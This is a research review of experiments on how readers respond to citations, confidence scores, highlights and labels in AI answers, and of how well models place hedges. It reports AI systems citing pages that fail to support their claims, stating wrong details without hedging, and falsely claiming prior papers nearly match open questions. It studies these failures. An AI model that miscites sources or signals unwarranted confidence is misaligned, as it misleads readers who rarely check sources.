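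Other studies look at which of two AI answers people prefer. In *Search Arena* (2025), people preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations increased this preference almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This seems to conflict with the finding that people trust an answer with five citations no more than an answer with one. But people may notice a difference in number more easily when they see two answers side by side, and they can prefer an answer without believing it more. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the preference for more citations was no longer significant among conversations in which both answers cited news sources, although this left fewer conversations to analyse.

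People who compare answers about scientific literature seem to judge citations more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), they gave less weight to the number of citations and preferred ones that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Judges could see such a mismatch on the page without opening any source.

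### Faulty links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 participants, recruited to represent US adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Each group saw either the plain answers or the same answers with an addition, such as clickable references or coloured highlights. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

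References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects were statistically reliable but very small. People who saw references also spent about six seconds longer on each page.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant saw three of these faulty answers. Trust was practically unchanged (0.02 points lower, which could be chance), and people didn't react to either kind of fault.

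The paper concludes that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people didn't react when one of an answer's links was bad. It didn't test answers whose references were all invented. Readers might notice fake references sooner in those answers, especially if they clicked on several links.

One of Google's own answers, about government policies to fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article about fighting deflation. A reader who opened the link would have found a real article recommending those policies, and would have caught the error only by noticing that they were for the opposite problem. The researchers left this answer out of the comparison between good and faulty links.

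Another group saw highlights that the researchers added by hand. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colours.

Li and Aral take this to mean that showing a system's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But no version had only green highlights, so the orange ones could account for the entire drop. Since those marked disputed claims, some loss of trust was appropriate. Readers rated whole answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted the orange sentences more than the rest.

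### Can sources help readers reject a wrong answer?

More trust helps readers only if it goes to the right claims. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) with 308 people in the United States. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the internet.

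| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a marker of established claims should. But about two-thirds of people still accepted the wrong answer when it had sources and no explanation. They were also more confident in their final answers than people who saw a wrong answer without sources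 (5.43 against 4.92 out of 7).

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, though people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. Discouragingly, most people who clicked still got the question wrong.

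All the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so they could contradict Theta when it was wrong. 45 participants said they had gone against Theta because the sources contradicted it. Another 29 said they had rejected answers that came without sources, which would have worked badly here because the researchers had given sources to as many wrong answers as right ones.

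Some readers also caught errors without opening any links. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the consistent wrong answers. Because the contradictions arose naturally and in only three answers, the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that readers who never open the links can be more likely to notice an error when the explanation visibly contradicts itself.

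A longer explanation is a poor substitute for the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model. The explanations let people judge the data quickly but led them to trust the tool too much, which made them less likely to detect errors.

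Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will look at the sources either. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate answers from their nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students moved the mouse over references less than a quarter of the time on every system, and clicked on them even less often. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the larger experiments.

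### How often do the sources support the claims?

Few readers open the sources, so they need most of the citations to be right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Software checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

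For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported between 39 per cent of claims (GPT-5 Mini) and 77 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5). A reader who glanced at the page behind a bad citation would usually find a real article on the right subject and could easily miss the error.

The method may have exaggerated the problem. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. The language model also classed uncertain cases as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand to calibrate it.

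The researchers also found that reports with more citations were not necessarily better supported. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations and had the lowest support of the commercial models. In a separate test, they raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. If so, a long list of sources could mean that the citations need more checking.

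Other audits give quite different figures. In the audit of Google's medical answers, the cited text supported about 57 per cent of the statements that the researchers could score, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 to 69 per cent. This estimate is corrected for an automated checker that was stricter than people. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis that found only one in nine claims unsupported. *DeepTRACE* (2025) puts citation accuracy between 40 and 80 per cent across several AI search and research systems.

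*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark with better results, in which cited pages supported 78 per cent of claims from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent from Claude with search.

Audits use different questions, systems and standards of support, so no single error rate covers them all. Models have also changed since most of these tests. But even if 94 per cent of citations supported their claims, a report with fifty citations would contain about three that didn't, and the reader wouldn't know which.

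### A display of verified claims

A system could check the sources itself and show readers the result. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a display, which they call Provenance Density, in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. A panel beside the text might report that 5 of 5 claims are verified and list some of the sources.

The 81 participants each read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, and others were polished fabrications that included details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with a banner labeling it AI-generated, and one with the panel. They rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10.

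| Signal | True summaries | Fabricated summaries | Discernment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

Without a signal, people couldn't tell true summaries from fabricated ones. They rated the fabricated ones slightly higher, but that difference could be chance. With the panel, they rated the true summaries far higher than the fabricated ones (d = 1.82). The true summaries also got their highest ratings with the panel, so it did more than make readers suspicious.

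The panel was always correct because the researchers set it by hand. It showed full verification beside every true summary and no verification beside any fabrication, so participants only had to believe it. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can use accurate information about evidence, but as Zhang and colleagues say, it gives an upper limit on how well the display could work.

The study also didn't test every signal with true and fabricated versions of every topic. Without a signal, the true summary was always about quantum computing, and the fabrications were about silk and matcha. With the AI label, the topics were reversed, and the fabrication was always about quantum computing. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, this would shrink the gap without a signal and widen it with the AI label. The topics could therefore explain some or all of the label's apparent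 benefit.

The panel's fabricated summary was always about matcha, while its true ones were about silk and quantum computing. The panel's gap is so large that the difference in topics probably doesn't explain all of it, but 4.15 isn't a reliable estimate for other subjects.

### From the display to a working score

To produce the panel automatically, a system would have to measure how well the evidence supports a text. Zhang and colleagues proposed this formula:

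score = (1 − P) × tanh[(sum of E^1.2 over all claims) ÷ 5]

E is the evidence for one claim. The software splits the text into claims, searches the web for each one and takes the top three results. Each result contributes its website's reputation multiplied by the cube of a match ratio. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government agencies, universities and Wikipedia, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. The match ratio is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords found in the result. Cubing the ratio penalises weak matches, so a result with half the keywords contributes only 0.125 times its website's reputation.

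The function tanh keeps the evidence part of the score between 0 and 1. The model answers the same question five times, and P is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other. If 3 of the 10 pairs do, the score falls by 30 per cent.

Suppose a claim has three perfect matches from sites with the top reputation. Then E is 3, and 3^1.2 is about 3.74. A text with only this claim has an evidence score of tanh(3.74 ÷ 5), or about 0.63. A text with two such claims has a score of about 0.90.

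This score wouldn't mark speculation well because its formula adds up the evidence without dividing by the number of claims. Despite its name, it is closer to a total than a density. If the writer in the example added ten guesses with no evidence to the two good claims, the evidence score would stay at 0.90.

The match ratio also measures shared words, regardless of what the source says about them. A page saying that the fish in Lake Tessen died of poison last August would be a perfect match for the claim that they suffocated last August.

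Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Of the answers, 150 were to questions that invite common misconceptions, and 50 were about recent events. GPT-4o judged 41 of the 200 answers to be false. The table gives the AUC for the evidence part of the formula, the consistency check and the two combined.

| Score | All 200 answers | Common misconceptions | Recent events |
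|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence density alone | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Consistency alone | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Pairing each of the 159 true answers with each of the 41 false ones gives 6,519 pairs. An AUC of 0.47 means that evidence density ranked the true answer above the false one in 47 per cent of these pairs (counting ties as half), which is no better than chance. A perfect measure would rank the true answer higher in every pair, as the panel did in the experiment with readers.

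Consistency did somewhat better, although it can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. The high figure for recent events is weak evidence, because only three of those answers were false. GPT-4o also judged them without reference answers, so some labels may be wrong.

Evidence density failed partly because many web pages can support a popular misconception. The formula is crude, and a system that read each source properly might do much better. But the test shows that counting matching sources can be a poor way to check a claim, even when the count gives extra weight to reputable websites.

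### Does dense citation favour old consensus?

A marker based on citation counts will tend to favour older claims, because new findings have had little time to be cited. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their score, which averaged 0.79 for questions about common misconceptions and 0.64 for those about recent events. They also warn that readers may take "unverified" to mean "untrue", and that the score could disadvantage oral histories, Indigenous knowledge and languages with little text online.

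They also see a benefit, because people should usually be more cautious about breaking news than about settled science. This is partly right under the evidence-based definition of speculation. A surprising result from one laboratory often isn't an established fact yet, and a marker that made it look like one would mislead readers.

However, a careful new experiment and a made-up claim could both have no citations, so the number of citations doesn't show which is which. Some claims are also settled as soon as they appear, such as an official election result or a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. In the test of 200 answers, those about common misconceptions had a higher average score than those about recent events, but GPT-4o judged more of them to be false (25 per cent compared with 6 per cent). The questions about misconceptions were designed to catch models out, so this doesn't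 mean that older knowledge is less reliable, but it does mean that a high score can come from how much people have written about a subject.

Models can add to this bias by citing older work that doesn't quite answer the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether AI systems could recognise questions that research had not yet answered. Six systems that were given a set of papers to work from claimed 38 times that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. A reader of those citations could easily think that someone had already done the research.

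When the systems checked their own claims again, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Readers would then see 14 claims, 9 of them correct, instead of 38 with 12 correct.

The same problem could arise with the golf-course sentence about Lake Tessen. A chatbot could find hundreds of pages explaining that fertiliser feeds algae and cite several of them, but none would show that fertiliser had reached this lake. If the county then tested the water and published the result, that page would be better evidence than all the others, though it would increase the number of sources by only one.

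## Is it better to mark single words, single claims or the whole answer?

Writers usually attach a hedge or a citation to a sentence, but software can mark a unit of any size. It can shade doubtful words, score each step of an argument, or print one percentage for the whole answer. The size of the unit is called granularity. A small unit shows readers exactly where the doubt is, but in experiments, shading single words has done little good, and even accurate marks on claims can mislead readers about the unmarked claims.

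### How a display gets its numbers

The easiest way to get a score for a whole answer is to ask the model for one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o mini give a score from 0 to 100 per cent with each answer, and displayed it as a bar.

Such a figure is hard to interpret when an answer makes several claims. Suppose the three sentences about Lake Tessen have 99, 80 and 50 per cent chances of being true. The average is about 76 per cent. The chance that all three are true, if they are independent, is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 40 per cent. A model could reasonably report either number, but readers couldn't tell from either one that the golf-course sentence is the least likely to be true.

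The researchers scored reasoning steps by having the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, then rate its uncertainty about each. The display showed these as connected boxes. The ratings were more specific than a single score, but they were still the model's assessment of its own work.

Scores for words come from the process that produces the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software records the logarithm of the probability of the token the model chose. If a word has several pieces, it averages their logarithms and converts the result:

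displayed uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

Averaging the log probabilities of a word's pieces makes the word look more certain than it was. Suppose the model writes "fertiliser" in three pieces, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.105 and −0.223, and their average is −0.340. Since exp(−0.340) is about 0.71, the display shows an uncertainty of 29 per cent. But the probability of the whole word is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36, so the model had a 64 per cent chance of writing something else.

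Even 64 per cent wouldn't be the chance that the claim is wrong, because the model might have been choosing between "fertiliser", "nutrients" and "chemicals", which would all have made roughly the same claim. The model could also assign a very high probability to every word in a popular myth. The highlights that Bo and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

### The same answers marked at three levels

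Villavicencio and colleagues tested all three displays on 192 people in the United States, nearly all of whom had a degree and none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions using AI answers, four of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw scores for words, reasoning steps or the whole answer. Every group saw the same wording in the answers. In the word version, a darker red background meant greater uncertainty. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

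| Scores shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Own answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the columns are not exactly consistent with each other. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so readers became more willing to accept answers but no better at choosing which to accept. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

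The researchers suggest that word-level scores reassure people. This is plausible, because readers may take the many pale words around a few dark ones as approved. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

Scores for reasoning steps hardly changed agreement, but people checked less. They clicked links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without scores, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34. (One interval in the paper's table of link clicks extends above 100 per cent, so some of these figures may be average numbers of clicks.) Scores for steps and for the whole answer also made people less confident in their own answers.

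Villavicencio and colleagues think that people may have used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence. People who saw it were about as accurate as those who didn't, so checking less did no obvious harm. But checking may not have helped much in this experiment because the questions were so hard. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. A display that discouraged people from opening a source might do more harm when the source could easily settle the question.

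The experiment can't show that granularity caused any of these differences, because the display and the way scores were calculated changed along with the level. One group saw a bar, another a diagram and another coloured text. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method and that forcing one design on all of them would be unrealistic, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare products. The diagram also laid out the arguments for and against each answer, and one participant said they hadn't checked because the diagram summarised all the key information. A diagram without scores might have had the same effect, and including one in the experiment would have helped to test this.

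The poor results for accuracy may also be due more to the scores themselves than to how much text each one covered. The researchers chose not to select answers with well-placed uncertainty, because current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. If wrong answers had similar scores to right ones, no bar, diagram or shading could have helped readers tell them apart.

### From sentences to claims

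Marking whole sentences is a compromise between marking single words and marking the whole answer, but sentences in AI answers often contain several claims. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used eight biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, these had 7.5 sentences and 34 separate facts, or about 4.5 facts per sentence, and 43 per cent of the facts were wrong. If the errors were scattered at random, about 92 per cent of sentences would contain at least one (1 − 0.57^4.5). Errors probably cluster, so the true figure may be lower, but marking every sentence that contains an error would still mark most of the text.

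U-Lens, the system built by Mei and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by marking passages of different sizes, from a single date to a whole paragraph. It also marks passages that seem to conflict. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one reader noticed that an answer gave 1054 as the year of an observation and later said the first detection was in 1968. Scores for single words could easily miss this conflict, because both dates might have had high confidence scores.

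Like the word-shading display, U-Lens uses token probabilities, but it doesn't show them directly. The researchers took 7,059 passages from 150 AI answers and had another AI model search the web to judge whether the evidence supported each one. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of support from the probabilities and other signals recorded as the text was written. A passage's priority for checking is:

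priority = 1 − estimated chance that the passage is supported

If the estimate for the golf-course sentence were 0.3, its priority would be 0.7. A score for the sentence is closer to what a reader wants to know than the chance of a particular word. The software scores a conflict between passages by its confidence that the conflict exists, so a 0.7 there means something different.

The highest-priority passages appear at the top of a list. Clicking one opens a card with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggestion for what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify. The reader can change how many passages appear and how much explanation they get.

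Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both used the same statistical model. Participants imagined that they were checking background material for a teammate and could investigate only five items in each text.

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
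| Checks spent on passages without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements of the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens therefore helped people find errors worth checking, but it is unclear whether it helped them judge correctly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points.

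Several participants said that when a sentence got a low rating, they wondered what was wrong with it. One participant found that U-Lens had split a claim about legal work into questions about the city, the firm and the number of firms. Eight of the 18 participants thought the explanations were repetitive or contained too much information.

The comparison favours giving readers a short list with reasons over labelling every sentence. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from marking smaller units, because U-Lens also ranked the passages, explained them and recommended actions. People followed its main recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks, so the recommendations probably don't account for all of the benefit. The texts came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers left out nearly flawless ones. A list of suspected errors would save less time on an answer with only one or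 two errors.

### Should a system hide doubtful claims?

If a system can identify a doubtful claim, it could leave the claim out instead of marking it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a cooperative conversation avoid saying things they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Readers may expect the same of an AI system. Do and Geyer describe an experiment with AI-written code in which participants couldn't understand why the AI highlighted its own mistakes instead of removing them.

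They tested several ways of treating doubtful content on 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Participants played journalists and read AI-written biographies of four people they knew almost nothing about. Human checkers had already decided which facts were wrong. One group saw the original text, another saw it with the wrong parts highlighted in orange, and a third saw it with the correct parts highlighted in blue. For the remaining groups, the researchers either replaced the wrong parts with "[..]" or made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

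After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Answer seemed correct (1–5) | Answer seemed complete (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| Wrong parts in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| Correct parts in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
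| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.78 | 3.43 |

People trusted the system significantly more when it removed the wrong parts or made them vague than in any other version. People who saw these two versions also judged statements more accurately than those who saw orange highlights, but not significantly more accurately than those who saw the original text. The low completeness score when text was missing could be due to chance.

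The result for orange highlights is surprising because the highlights were always right. A participant who rejected every orange statement and accepted everything else should have had a nearly perfect score, but many evidently didn't do this. People in this group also opened Wikipedia less often than those who saw the original text (37 per cent against 58 per cent), although this difference wasn't significant.

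Trust is a poor way to choose between these versions, because they weren't equally accurate. Readers were right to trust the text more once the errors were removed. Those who saw the original had good reason to trust it less than they did, because 43 per cent of its facts were wrong. Do and Geyer acknowledge that more trust isn't always desirable, especially when a system is flawed or a decision has serious consequences.

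The accuracy of people's judgements is a better measure, and it was also higher when errors were hidden. But hiding errors made the test easier, because participants could do well by accepting statements that appeared in the biography and rejecting those that didn't.

The experiment also relied on human checkers, and an automatic one would make mistakes. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the software flags 80 per cent of the wrong facts and 20 per cent of the right ones. Deleting the flagged facts would remove 12 errors and about 4 correct facts, leaving 18 facts, of which 3 were wrong and unmarked. That is a big improvement on the original, but the reader may assume that everything left is correct. If the software highlighted the flagged facts instead, the reader could look up the 4 correct ones and find that they were right.

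Hiding speculation is harder to justify than hiding known errors, because a guess such as the golf-course sentence may be true and worth testing. If an AI system deleted it, a reader who knew the lake well would also lose the chance to disagree. The marker "[..]" shows that something is missing but not what it was.

Making a claim vaguer works well when the main point is sound and a detail is wrong. For example, someone may have moved abroad in the 1950s, but not to Paris. The golf-course sentence has no well-supported main point to keep. "Pollution made the die-off worse" is less specific but still a guess, because nobody knows whether anything besides the heat contributed, and the vaguer wording makes the guess harder to test.

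Do and Geyer suggest hiding doubtful content until the reader moves the mouse over it. The content would still be available, but many people in the experiments on citations and probability terms never used such features. It might not matter much if readers miss a fact that is probably wrong and easy to leave out, but a guess that could affect a decision should be visible and labelled.

### What readers infer from unmarked claims

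When some claims have warnings, readers may assume that the rest are sound. One U-Lens user said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others worried about missing errors in the unmarked text or said they had barely read it.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and tested it with news headlines. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines had a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. The tag lowered the share of people who rated these headlines accurate from 22.0 to 18.7 per cent. But the share rose from 22.0 to 22.9 per cent for false headlines without a tag, and from 53.0 to 54.2 per cent for true ones. Overall, the rise for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the fall for tagged ones.

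These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. The next experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. One group saw the "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines, and another also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true ones.

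| Stamps shown | Would share a stamped false headline | Would share an unstamped false headline | Would share an unstamped true headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 to 16.0 per cent.

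The inference is partly reasonable, as Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model. In a simplified version, p is the share of claims that are true, d is the share of false claims that get a warning, and no true claim gets one by mistake. Then:

chance that an unmarked claim is true = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − d)]

In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, p was 0.5 and d was 0.75, so the chance that an unstamped headline was true was 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 80 per cent. This matches the count, since 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Readers therefore had good reason to believe unstamped headlines more than before. When the true headlines had stamps as well, only four true and four false ones had no stamp, and the chance fell back to 50 per cent.

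Warnings can mislead readers who overestimate how many false claims the system catches. If it catches only a tenth of them, the chance that an unmarked claim is true is 53 per cent, barely higher than without warnings. A reader who thinks it catches three-quarters will assume the chance is 80 per cent. Users are rarely told what share of its errors an AI system marks, and often nobody knows.

Partial marking can still be worthwhile. In the second experiment, the "FALSE" stamps lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 29.8 to about 21 per cent, even counting the four without a stamp, because most of the false headlines were stamped. If the two effects stayed the same size at lower coverage, warnings would do more harm than good when they covered fewer than about one false headline in five, based on the first experiment, or one in three, based on the second. The actual threshold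 could be lower, since readers who see very few warnings might not assume that the other headlines have passed a check.

Later experiments found similar effects with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts. Six contained AI images, and in the label groups three of those six had a label. The labels made people doubt that the events in the labelled images had happened, and made them slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled images. The effect on unlabelled images was about a fifth as large as the effect on labelled ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labelling only some images made the others seem more authentic.

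Even complete labelling can mislead readers. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in Europe and the United States posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw a label on every AI image, and another saw some labels in the wrong places. People who saw labels were less likely than those who saw none to believe false claims with AI images. But they were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled ones.

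In this case, readers seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false" and the lack of a label to mean "true". A label for speculation could have the same problem. Some readers may take "speculative" to mean "wrong", or assume an unmarked sentence is established when the system has not assessed it.

If only the sentence about the golf course at Lake Tessen had a "Speculative" label, the sentence about the heatwave would look more like a fact, even though nobody examined the fish. Labelling every sentence avoids this. The second headline experiment supports marking sound claims as well as doubtful ones. So does an earlier study that Do and Geyer describe, in which readers preferred a display that coloured every phrase by how factual it was. Li and Aral's green and orange highlights in AI search answers marked both support and doubt, as did the panel of verified claims that Zhang and colleagues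 tested.

Labels on all 34 facts in a biography would make it tedious to read, but labelling only some claims can put readers off the others. "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, so a missing label could count against an established claim that the system simply hadn't checked. A system could label the important claims and state that unmarked sentences are unchecked, but readers may still misunderstand. In the second headline experiment, the researchers told people that an unstamped headline was either true or unchecked, and more than a third still thought it had passed a check. A visible "not checked" label on the claims that matter to a decision might work better, though none of these experiments tested one in an AI answer.

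## Do AI systems place the markers correctly and keep them when rewriting?

A marker on the wrong claim can mislead even a reader who notices and understands it. Suppose a chatbot wrote that warm water "probably" holds less oxygen than cold water, and stated as fact that fertiliser from the golf course made the die-off in Lake Tessen worse. A careful reader would doubt the physics and believe the guess, while a reader who ignored the hedge would at least be right about the physics.

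In many of the experiments where markers helped readers, people had placed the markers, which avoided this problem. For example, the panel of verified claims was always right, and so were the fact-checkers' tags on false headlines. Markers in ordinary AI answers would bring the same benefits only if the system could correctly identify which of its claims should have them.

### Confidence and accuracy

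A hedge can match the model's internal confidence without matching its accuracy, which is how often its answers are right. Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours one answer over the alternatives. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

Suppose a model explains the fish die-off 20 times and gives lack of oxygen as the cause 19 times, so its internal confidence is about 95 per cent. Writing that the fish "almost certainly" suffocated would match that confidence, while "possibly" would understate it. But if only 60 per cent of the claims the model makes with that much confidence are true, "almost certainly" will still mislead readers.

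Readers need hedges that match how accurate the claims are. Testing whether hedges match the model's internal confidence is still useful, because a mismatch there needs a different remedy from misplaced confidence. Better wording could help if the model's words don't follow its confidence, but if the confidence itself is misplaced, more faithful wording will only reproduce the error.

The experiments mostly use factual questions with known answers, so they show whether models can mark likely errors. They only partly test whether models can mark speculation, because a guess that happens to be right should still be marked as a guess.

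### Early models and long answers

AI models in 2023 seldom hedged unless asked to. Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine of them, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5 per cent of answers contained a hedge or booster. Across prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a sign of certainty or both, 20 per cent of answers contained a booster and 14 per cent a hedge.

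Answers with boosters were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with hedges 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The markers therefore carried some information, but 47 per cent of the confident answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training stage in which the model learns from people's comparisons of answers, because people tended to prefer answers that didn't express uncertainty.

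It is harder to place markers correctly in long answers, because the model has to choose which of many claims to hedge. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to describe people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question listed details to include, such as a film's director and running time, and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. The researchers also asked about each detail separately five times, and counted it as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong.

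GPT-4 hedged 6 per cent of the details it didn't know, the highest rate of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged about 1 per cent. Many hedges were on details the model knew. Only 14 per cent of GPT-4's hedges were on unknown details, compared with 58 per cent for Qwen2 7B, the best model by this measure.

Some of those apparently misplaced hedges may have been reasonable. The researchers counted a model as knowing a detail even if it got it right only once in five tries, and a hedge is justified at that rate. This doesn't excuse the models for stating, without any hedge, nearly all the details they had got wrong in all five tries. Yang and colleagues found that extra training generally helped more than a better prompt. Training on long answers also helped with short ones, but not the other way round.

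### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

A model could use "fairly certain" in an odd way and still be useful if it used the phrase consistently, because readers could learn from experience how far to trust it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, for this consistency, using seven question sets on subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic. For each phrase, they calculated how often the answers containing it were right.

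A reader who has learned what a chatbot's hedges mean on one subject can't safely apply that knowledge to another. Using the accuracy of answers marked with a hedge such as "fairly certain" on one batch of questions to predict their accuracy on a second batch gave an average error of about 8 percentage points when both batches came from the same set of questions, but about 18 points when they came from different sets. Percentages that the models stated themselves were off by about 17 points.

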